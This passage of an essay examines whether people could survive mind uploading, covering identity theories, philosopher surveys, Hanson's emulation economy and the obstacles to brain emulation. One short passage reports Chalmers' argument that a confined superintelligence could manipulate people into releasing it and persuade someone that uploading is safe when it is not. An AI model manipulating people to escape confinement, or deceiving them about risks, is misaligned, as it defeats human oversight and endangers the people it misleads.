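| DigiDave isn't Dave when BioDave exists too | Optimists who think Dave survives as both | Survival no longer requires being the same individual |
| Destroying the old brain doesn't change who DigiDave is | Optimists who hold a closest-continuer view | Whether Dave survives depends on what happens to something else |
| No monthly operation ends Dave | Pessimists about every kind of uploading | One neuron can be fatal, or survival comes in degrees |
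| If Dave survives slow replacement, he survives instant replacement | Pessimists about instant uploading only | They have to explain what the slow process adds |

Chalmers thinks the optimist's best option is to say that Dave survives as both, and the pessimist's is to say that the intermediate stages matter. He leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but would hesitate before undergoing it. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading.

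### Memories and their copies

Most optimists rely on some theory of psychological continuity. Locke tied a person's identity to memory, and in 1785 Thomas Reid replied with the story of a brave officer. As a young man, the officer remembers being flogged as a boy. As an old general, he remembers his time as a young officer but not the flogging. If memory determined identity, the general would be the same person as the officer, and the officer the same person as the boy, but the general wouldn't be the same person as the boy.

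Later theories avoid this by requiring only an overlapping chain of memories and other psychological links. An upload would continue Ann's chain, so if such a chain is enough to make someone the same person, the upload would be Ann.

The main difficulty, as with a second brain chip, is that such chains can branch. If a technician loads Ann's scan into two computers, neither upload has a better claim to be Ann than the other, and they can't both be her. Branching also happens in nature. The Oxford Uehiro Centre notes that about 1 in 200 early embryos splits into identical twins, who are not numerically identical to each other or to the embryo.

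The usual remedy is to add a rule that a person survives only if the chain doesn't branch. Olson finds this rule arbitrary, and it has strange consequences. Nondestructive uploading would kill Dave, because it creates a branch, and the man who walked out of the clinic would be someone else. If Martians secretly scanned Olson's brain and started up a copy, he would cease to exist mid-sentence, and nobody would notice. A defender can add that when the chain branches, the person with the original body is the one who survives, but then has to explain why the body matters only in those cases.

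In another objection, Olson imagines that the British and Austrian Wittgenstein Societies each have a scan of the philosopher's brain from shortly before his death in 1951. The British want only a replica to answer their questions, because they feel that he has suffered enough. The Austrians want Wittgenstein himself. Both societies would have to do exactly the same thing, so if psychological continuity is enough for survival, the British can't make a mere replica without bringing him back.

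Olson thinks the best defence may be to treat people as extended in time, with childhood and old age as parts. If a scan leads to two uploads, two people existed all along and shared their earlier stages, like two railway lines that share a track before they separate. This removes the contradiction, but it means the number of people sitting in Ann's chair today depends on what a technician does next year. Whether the Austrians have brought back Wittgenstein also becomes a question about how we use the word "person".

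Kurzweil's claim that a person *is* a pattern avoids branching more simply. Two printed copies of *Moby-Dick* are the same book, and two uploads with Ann's pattern would likewise be the same person. But Kurzweil counts a copy made while the original is still alive as a different person, which he can't do if the person is the pattern. Olson's main objection is that patterns don't change. When people move their chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs take on a different pattern, but the square pattern doesn't become round. Ann changes when she falls asleep and wakes up, so she can at most be a thing that *has* a pattern. Brains and rocks also have patterns, and it doesn't follow that anyone can upload them.

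### Olson's central dogma

Olson thinks that branching and duplication are symptoms of a deeper mistake. The "central dogma of transhumanism" is his name for the assumption that technology could move a person from a human organism to a computer. His argument against it is short:

1. People are material things.
2. A material thing can replace all its matter over time, but not all at once.
3. Ordinary uploading transfers information and no matter.

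Olson thinks we are probably organisms. If so, uploading can't move a person into a computer, just as nobody can send a dog by telegraph. A human organism was once an embryo, which isn't true of any computer. Scanning might kill the organism or leave it unharmed, but either way it stays where it is.

The first premise is very plausible, and the second is true of dogs and stones. The standard objection appeals to brain transplants. If surgeons put Ann's brain into another body, most people would say that she had moved, although nearly all of her organism stayed behind. A few philosophers conclude that a person is a brain and not a whole animal. This view handles the transplant better, but it doesn't help the case for uploading, because scanning doesn't move a brain either.

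Gradual replacement is a harder case for Olson. He doubts that anyone believes people could survive gradual but not instant uploading, and he finds it hard to see what could explain the difference. Yet his own second premise offers an explanation, since in gradual replacement some old matter always remains while the new matter becomes part of the whole. Organisms can also have artificial parts. If Ann could live with a metal hip, perhaps she could live with a silicon brain, as long as it stayed in her living body. On a biological view, she still couldn't move from that body to a data centre.

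### The closest continuer

According to *closest-continuer* theories, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, provided the relation is close enough. If BioDave exists, he is the closest continuer and therefore Dave, but if the clinic destroys the brain, DigiDave is. This matches many people's reactions to both cases.

The trouble is that a person's identity then depends on events that have nothing to do with them. Suppose a computer in Oslo starts running Ann's upload while her brain is in Lima, due to be destroyed. If the technician in Lima destroys the brain, Ann has survived in Oslo, but if he revives her instead, the upload is somebody else, even though nothing in Oslo is different.

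Preserved brains create a worse problem for the closest-continuer theory. Chalmers imagines engineers making uploads from a stored brain and later reactivating the brain itself. Suppose an upload of Ann lives for fifty years before her brain wakes up. During those years, the upload is her closest continuer. When the brain wakes, either the upload stops being Ann, even though it remembers fifty years of being her, or the woman who wakes up with Ann's own brain isn't Ann. A closest-continuer theorist could accept either conclusion, but neither seems attractive.

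### Survival without identity

Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that we shouldn't be so concerned with identity. He considered a case in which surgeons put the two halves of a person's brain into different bodies, and both halves work well. The original person can't be identical to both resulting people. But each has everything the original could have wanted from survival, and having two such successors doesn't seem as bad as having none. Parfit concluded that what matters is a certain kind of psychological continuity with someone in the future, even if that person isn't numerically identical to oneself.

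On this view, Dave can survive uploading as both BioDave and DigiDave. The view also explains why destroying BioDave makes no difference to DigiDave's relation to Dave. Awkwardly, DigiDave might then have as good a claim to Dave's house as BioDave does.

Olson imagines that kidnappers are going to copy him into a computer without harming his body, and will then torture either the man with his body or the computer person. They let him choose which. If uploading preserved what matters, a completely selfish person should be indifferent. Olson says he would much rather they tortured the computer person, and he suspects others would too.

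Most people would probably share that preference, but it doesn't show that uploading preserves nothing that matters. BioDave has both Dave's psychology and his body, so anyone who gives bodies even a little weight will protect BioDave first. In a fairer test, there would be no biological survivor, and the question would be whether a selfish, dying Ann would give up anything to spare her upload from torture. Olson assumes that the answer can't depend on whether her body survives, which a closest-continuer theorist would dispute. He also admits that his reactions might be mistaken.

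This reflects a disagreement about whether any fact about survival is left over once the physical and mental facts are known. Suppose Ann knows all of those facts about herself and her upload, including what caused what. On what Chalmers calls the *further-fact* view, she could still wonder whether she will survive, and there would be a right answer. On the *deflationary* view, she would have nothing left to find out. She will have certain biological, causal and psychological links to the upload, and she has similar links, plus a few more, to the woman who wakes up in her bed tomorrow. Uploading would then be not much worse than a night's sleep, but only because sleep preserves less than people suppose. Chalmers doesn't know which view is right.

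### Do distance and speed matter?

Many people would accept having their neurons replaced with devices over a hundred months of surgery but would refuse scan-and-copy, in which the brain is scanned and destroyed and an artificial one is built elsewhere. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that this combination makes no sense. They link the two procedures through a third, instant replacement, in which devices beside all the neurons take over when someone flips a master switch. All three procedures produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom.

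They argue that scan-and-copy and instant replacement differ only in distance. Even a device right beside a neuron is 10 to 100 microns from it, centre to centre, so the neuron's function always moves a little. If a person can survive a move of microns but not one of metres, there must be either a sharp limit or a range of distances over which the old person gradually gives way to a new one. A sharp limit looks arbitrary, and nobody can explain why a brain built slightly further away should be 30 per cent Ann and 70 per cent someone else.

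Instant and slow replacement differ only in speed, and Wiley and Koene see no reason why any particular speed should be fatal. They conclude that people survive either all three procedures or none, and they favour the view that people survive all three.

One of their supporting points is weak. They add up the tiny distances for all the neurons and get hundreds or thousands of kilometres, which makes a few metres across a room look trivial. But nothing travels that total distance, just as nobody travels a kilometre when a thousand people each take a one-metre step.

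The best reply is that identical products can have different histories. A ship whose planks are replaced one by one is still the old ship, while one built from its drawings is new. In slow replacement, each new device works alongside Ann's remaining neurons, so it is part of her thinking before the last neuron is replaced. Scan-and-copy has no such stage. On this account, a copy built one micron away would still be a copy, because distance doesn't matter in itself.

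This reply is harder to defend when the replacement is faster. As the surgeons work faster, the new devices spend less time alongside the old neurons, and if a master switch makes the change all at once, they spend none. Defenders of the reply have to accept a blurred boundary between procedures that preserve the person and those that don't, somewhere between years and an instant. Wiley and Koene object that blurred boundaries make sense only when the two ends clearly differ, as a heap differs from a single grain, and that here whether the ends differ is in dispute. Still, their argument does not answer someone who agrees that the procedures are equivalent and concludes that all of them kill.

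### Could physics forbid copying?

These puzzles assume that someone could copy a mind as exactly as a computer file. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) asks whether physics allows that.

He thinks copying would cause trouble even for people with no interest in philosophy, because they would no longer know what to expect. In a puzzle he adapts from Nick Bostrom, an experimenter tosses a fair coin while you are unconscious in a white room. On tails she wakes you there. On heads she wakes a thousand copies of you, one in a white room and 999 in blue ones. You wake up in a white room. If the chance of heads was one half before you saw the colour, it is now 1 in 1,001, since only one copy in a thousand would see white. If all thousand rooms were white, many people would still say one half, but no one can give that answer in both versions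 without breaking the rules of probability.

Aaronson can see only one way to avoid the problem, which is that minds might be impossible to copy perfectly. According to the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no process can turn one unknown quantum state into two copies of it. If microscopic quantum details in Ann's brain sometimes affect what she does, a scanner couldn't capture them all without disturbing her brain, and the copy would not behave exactly as she would have.

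Aaronson presents this as an open scientific question and is sceptical of the larger theory he builds on it. He insists that the awkwardness of copying is no evidence that it is impossible. He also thinks there is overwhelming evidence that the brain computes and stores information classically at the scale neuroscientists study. Ann's memories could then be copied even if some microscopic details couldn't. Those details change from moment to moment in any living brain, so it's hard to see why she would need an exact record of them to survive.

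If quantum states did matter, that would, surprisingly, help some optimists. Physicists can move an unknown quantum state from one particle to another, but the original particle loses it. A person who depended on such states could never coexist with an exact duplicate, so the case of the two Daves couldn't arise, but a destructive transfer might still be possible in principle. The destination would have to hold quantum states, which an ordinary computer can't.

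### What philosophers think

Chalmers reports that in a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive teletransportation, and 31 per cent the view that they die. Their answers mostly followed their theories of personal identity. Among those who held a psychological view, 67 per cent chose survival and 22 per cent death. Among those who held a biological view, 12 per cent chose survival and 70 per cent death.

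Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report the results of the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which also asked about uploading:

| Question in 2020 | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransportation | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

Philosophers' views on teletransportation changed little between the two surveys. Among comparable departments, with answers counted in the same way, the share who said that a person would survive it stayed at 36 per cent, while the share who said that the person would die rose from 31 to 34 per cent. The surveys' overall results can't be compared directly, because the 2020 survey covered a much broader group and counted answers differently.

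The uploading result is harder to interpret. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* describes the case only as "brain replaced by digital emulation", without saying whether the emulation is conscious or how quickly the replacement happens. Someone who thinks emulations have no experiences would naturally answer "death", whatever their theory of identity. Bourget and Chalmers found that philosophers who thought AI systems could be conscious were more likely to choose survival, with a correlation of 0.36. Answers on uploading and teletransportation were much more strongly correlated, at 0.65. Since a teletransporter produces a living brain, doubts about machine consciousness probably explain part of the 14-point difference between the shares who answered "death" in the two cases.

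## Whether a singularity would make reproduction possible

Suppose that a good enough emulation of Ann would be conscious and would be Ann. Somebody still has to build it, and emulation has so far produced only rough models of worms and flies. People who expect a singularity usually expect superintelligent machines to do the rest. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence could solve any scientific or engineering problem that has a solution.
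2. Reproducing a person in a machine is such a problem.
3. If superintelligent machines could reproduce people, they would do so, or people would use them to do it.

Solving a problem may require experiments, factories, or evidence that no longer exists, as well as thinking. Being able to do something also doesn't give anyone a reason to do it.

A singularity could therefore happen without anyone being reproduced, even if the machines are friendly. Superintelligent systems might run the world's laboratories from 2035 and still need twenty years of work on living brains to produce the first human emulation. Ann, who is eighty in 2035, would probably die before then.

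Reproduction could also happen without a singularity. A government could spend trillions of dollars on mapping one volunteer's brain. If the resulting emulation ran at a hundredth of normal speed, taking ten minutes to finish a sentence, it might still be a real person, but adding one such person wouldn't speed up technology.

### Emulations that cause the singularity

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson reverses the usual order by assuming that scanners, models of brain cells and computers become good enough to emulate human brains before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. He calls the emulated people "ems".

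In Hanson's scenario, the first em, or brain emulation, is very expensive to make, but each further copy requires only another computer. Employers can copy a good engineer as often as they can buy hardware, so wages fall towards the cost of running an em. Most ems are copies of perhaps a thousand or fewer unusually productive people, and a typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human. Hanson expects the economy to double every month or so, instead of every fifteen years. The whole age might last only a year or two of calendar time.

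In this scenario, reproducing persons *causes* the singularity. The acceleration doesn't require anyone to become cleverer. Ems don't have to grow up, so a company can add them as fast as factories make computers. If an em earns enough in a month to pay for a second em's hardware, the workforce can double every month. Ems who design better computers then shorten the doubling time.

Hanson's order, with emulation arriving before AI, looked unlikely by late 2026 because machine learning had got much further than emulation. Emulation could still come first if progress in AI stalled for a long time, and some people are working on emulation, including Eon Systems, which lists Hanson as an adviser. But his scenario offers little to most people who want to live on in a machine, because its economy would run on copies of a thousand people and there would be no economic need to scan anyone else.

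### What more intelligence could change

If superintelligence comes first, how much it helps depends on what is holding emulation back.

| Obstacle | What more intelligence could do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing neurons in brain images | Remove it | The images are already on a computer |
| Building brain models | Remove most of it | This is mainly software, though the models need measurements |
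| Designing scanners | Remove it | This is engineering |
| Making scanners and chips | Shorten it | Factories take time to build |
| Experiments on living tissue | Shorten them | Cells and animals develop at their own pace |
| Trials on people | Shorten them | Some harms take years to appear |
| Brains that no longer exist | Make better guesses | The evidence has gone |
| Whether a copy is conscious, or the same person | Perhaps nothing | No measurement decides between the answers |

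Tracing is the clearest example of an obstacle that a singularity would remove. Tracing a human brain at the rate of the male fly project would take about 23 million years of human labour. A million AI systems that traced as accurately as people and ten times as fast would finish in a little over two years.

Experiments on living tissue are harder to speed up. Suppose that working out how human synapses change during learning takes twenty rounds of six-month experiments, each depending on the results of the last, for a total of ten years. A superintelligence might choose its experiments well enough to need only five rounds, and might halve the length of each, which would cut the total to fifteen months. But some memories take weeks to settle in a mouse's brain, and forcing them to settle in a day would change the process being studied.

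Scientists who use AI already report a mild version of this problem. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Forty-one per cent had a bigger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25 per cent had a smaller one.

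The scientists came from online panels, which may have included too many frequent AI users, and they were judging their own work. A growing backlog means that ideas are arriving faster than anyone can test them, not that science has slowed down, and the ideas that do get tested may be better. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can improve the design of the next experiment even where laboratory work sets the pace. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) adds that a simulation may be worth running first if it would settle a large branch of later work. So the survey supports "shorten" better than "stop". In another survey, reported in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), 98 per cent of scientists expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though all the respondents were on a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

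How much AI helps also depends on the field. Codreanu told Hall that a mathematical proof can be checked with formal rules alone, but checking a prediction about what a protein does requires making the protein and testing it in a living system. Brain emulation is more like protein research, because it also depends on experiments. James Zou, who builds automated laboratories at Stanford, said that these laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

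Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) includes scenarios for how much AI could increase research output. According to the Korean summary *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), AI's present abilities could roughly double output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step could raise it 15- or 16-fold. These figures come from assumptions fed through an economic model and are not forecasts. Both fields need very little laboratory work, so neuroscience would presumably gain less from the same automation.

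Medical trials show both the delay and a way to reduce it. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a new trial an AI-designed drug for a progressive lung disease. The trial is due to enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks, Sanders reports, and designing the drug faster wouldn't make the patients' lungs respond any sooner. Trials of drugs against ageing could take decades. According to McGill, an American government programme called PROSPR aims to get answers in one to three years by finding early biological signs that predict later health. It can look for those signs in studies that have already followed people for years, but no such studies exist for uploads.

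Once an emulation was running, though, some tests would be quick. At a thousand times human speed, an upload would live through ten years in under four days, so engineers could soon find out whether uploads tend to go mad. Finding out whether the upload had changed as Ann would have could still take ten years, because Ann lives at ordinary speed.

Whether the upload is conscious and whether it is Ann are separate questions. Chalmers points out that we have no "consciousness meter", and a superintelligence might not be able to build one. It might still find a decisive argument that philosophers have missed, but people would have trouble knowing whether to trust it. Chalmers also argues that a superintelligence confined to a virtual world could use its knowledge of human psychology to persuade people to let it out. A machine that persuasive could probably convince Ann that uploading was safe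 even if it wasn't.

### Rebuilding someone from records

Most people who have ever lived left no brain to scan, because burial or cremation destroyed it. No spacecraft can catch up with the light their bodies gave off or reflected into space, which is now about a hundred light years away for someone who died in 1926.

Reconstructive uploading, in which a superintelligence would rebuild a person from records, is meant to help such people. The hope is older than computers. Villegas describes the Russian Cosmists, followers of the philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov, who saw resurrecting their ancestors as "the common task".

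The records seem to hold far less information than a brain. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day for seventy years says about 400 million words. At roughly 10 bits per word, a complete transcript holds half a gigabyte. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses. In 2015 Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues estimated from a rat's hippocampus that the size of a synapse can store about 4.7 bits, which would give a human brain about 60 terabytes. That is about 120,000 times as much as the transcript, and it doesn't include which neurons connect to which.

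Filming everything Ann did wouldn't close the gap. If people make choices at about 10 bits per second, eighty years of waking life contain only about 2 gigabytes of choices. A recording of everything she *saw and heard* would contain far more and might help rebuild her memories, but very few people have anything like one.

Chalmers replies, reasonably, that all human brains have a lot of structure in common. A superintelligence that understood brains in general wouldn't need Ann's records to learn how people keep their balance or recognise a face. It would need only what distinguishes her from everybody else. If that were a millionth of the 60 terabytes, it would be 60 megabytes, much less than the transcript. Nobody knows the real fraction, so comparing sizes can't show that reconstruction is impossible.

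But half a gigabyte of records is no use if they leave out the information needed. Ann may have talked about lunch thousands of times and never mentioned that she regretted her marriage. Suppose the records leave open a hundred independent yes-or-no facts about her inner life. Then about a million trillion trillion possible persons fit them equally well. A superintelligence could use what it knows about people in general to guess the likelier answers. If it were 90 per cent sure of each, it would still get ten wrong on average, and its chance of getting them all right would be about 1 in 38,000. Once it had drawn every conclusion the records support, more intelligence wouldn't improve those odds.

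Ten mistakes might not matter much, since living people misremember their own lives too. But the figure of a hundred open facts is made up, and the real number could be in the millions. The mistakes would also mostly concern Ann's private life, where neither her friends nor the copy could detect them.

Even perfect records would leave a puzzle about identity. Chalmers imagines a twin whose brain scans are identical to his. An upload rebuilt from his scans would match the twin just as well, so it is unclear why the upload would be him. Someone who thinks it would be can reply that the scans came from his brain. Chalmers doesn't find this easy to accept, because it is hard to see how using one of two identical scans instead of the other could produce a different person.

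The defender's answer also covers less of the copy when the records are thin, because the parts based on Ann's letters have a causal link to her, but the guesses come from facts about other people. If Ann wants to be reproduced, she should have her brain preserved rather than rely on her diaries.

### Somebody has to build it, and people have to accept it

Even if every technical obstacle were overcome, people might not end up in machines. Chalmers lists four possible outcomes for people after a singularity: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He thinks isolation would resemble a country that shuts itself off from progress elsewhere. Living alongside the machines as inferiors might not work, because the machines would think so much faster than people. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent too, and thinks keeping up with the machines would eventually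 require giving up the biological brain entirely.

Uploading alone isn't enough for integration, however. An upload of Ann would have her memories, her temper and her trouble with fractions. Without further enhancement, she would still be the machines' inferior, even though she ran on hardware as they do. Isolated people might also be uploads, if they lived in a virtual world of their own. So persons could be reproduced in machines under any outcome except extinction, but only integration seems to require it.

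Someone would also have to choose to reproduce people in machines. Chalmers lists disinclination and deliberate prevention among the things that could prevent a singularity, and both could stop uploading as well. Machines might not be inclined to upload people unless their designers had made them value it. Governments might hold the technology back for reasons unrelated to uploading. According to Sanders, Sam Altman said in December 2026 that governments will need to limit how intelligent AI can get relative to people. Such a limit could keep AI below the level that emulation research needs. Altman doesn't think the limit has to last forever, because he expects people to get smarter.

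People would also have to accept uploading. More than half of the philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey regarded it as death, and a regulator might hesitate to license it for that reason. The first volunteers would probably be dying people with little to lose. Chalmers expects opinion to change once gradual uploading is under way, because the uploaded will say that everything seems the same, and the idea that the process is killing them will come to seem "faintly ridiculous". He may be right, but a functional duplicate would say the same thing even if the original had died, so uploading could become popular without anyone knowing whether people survive it.

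### Is uploading "imminent"?

In 2026 some people were saying that all this was about to happen. McGill traces the claim to Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and entrepreneur who said on the *Moonshots* podcast that "uploading is imminent and longevity escape velocity is either here or imminent". (Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year.) He was arguing that people alive today should care about the Sun making the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, and he mentioned uploading only as a reason they might still be around. According to McGill, nobody asked him to define his terms.

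Wissner-Gross had been more specific in March. TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026) reports him as saying that people could move their minds to the cloud in five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036. It also says that Eon was starting to raise money to emulate mice and eventually humans, and it describes him as a co-founder, though the company's website calls him "Founding Advisor". He therefore had a reason to sound optimistic. He compared the fly demonstration to level one or two in self-driving cars, where a human still has to drive. He also applies other milestones loosely, since he thinks AGI arrived in 2020 with GPT-3.

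His dates require very fast progress. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses by 2024 was a cubic millimetre, and a whole brain is about 1.3 million times as big. To map a whole brain by 2036, researchers would have to double the mapped volume every seven months from 2024 on. To do it by 2031, they would have to double it every four months.

Wissner-Gross could answer that past trends don't matter, because he thinks we are "in the middle of a singularity". His forecast would then depend on superintelligence doing nearly all the work, and mapping a brain is the part it could speed up most. It would also have to find out how human synapses change, build the scanners and test the result on people. If superintelligence arrived in 2030, it would have six years at most to do all this by his later date. This is possible, but neither the fly demonstration nor the present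 pace of laboratory work makes it likely.
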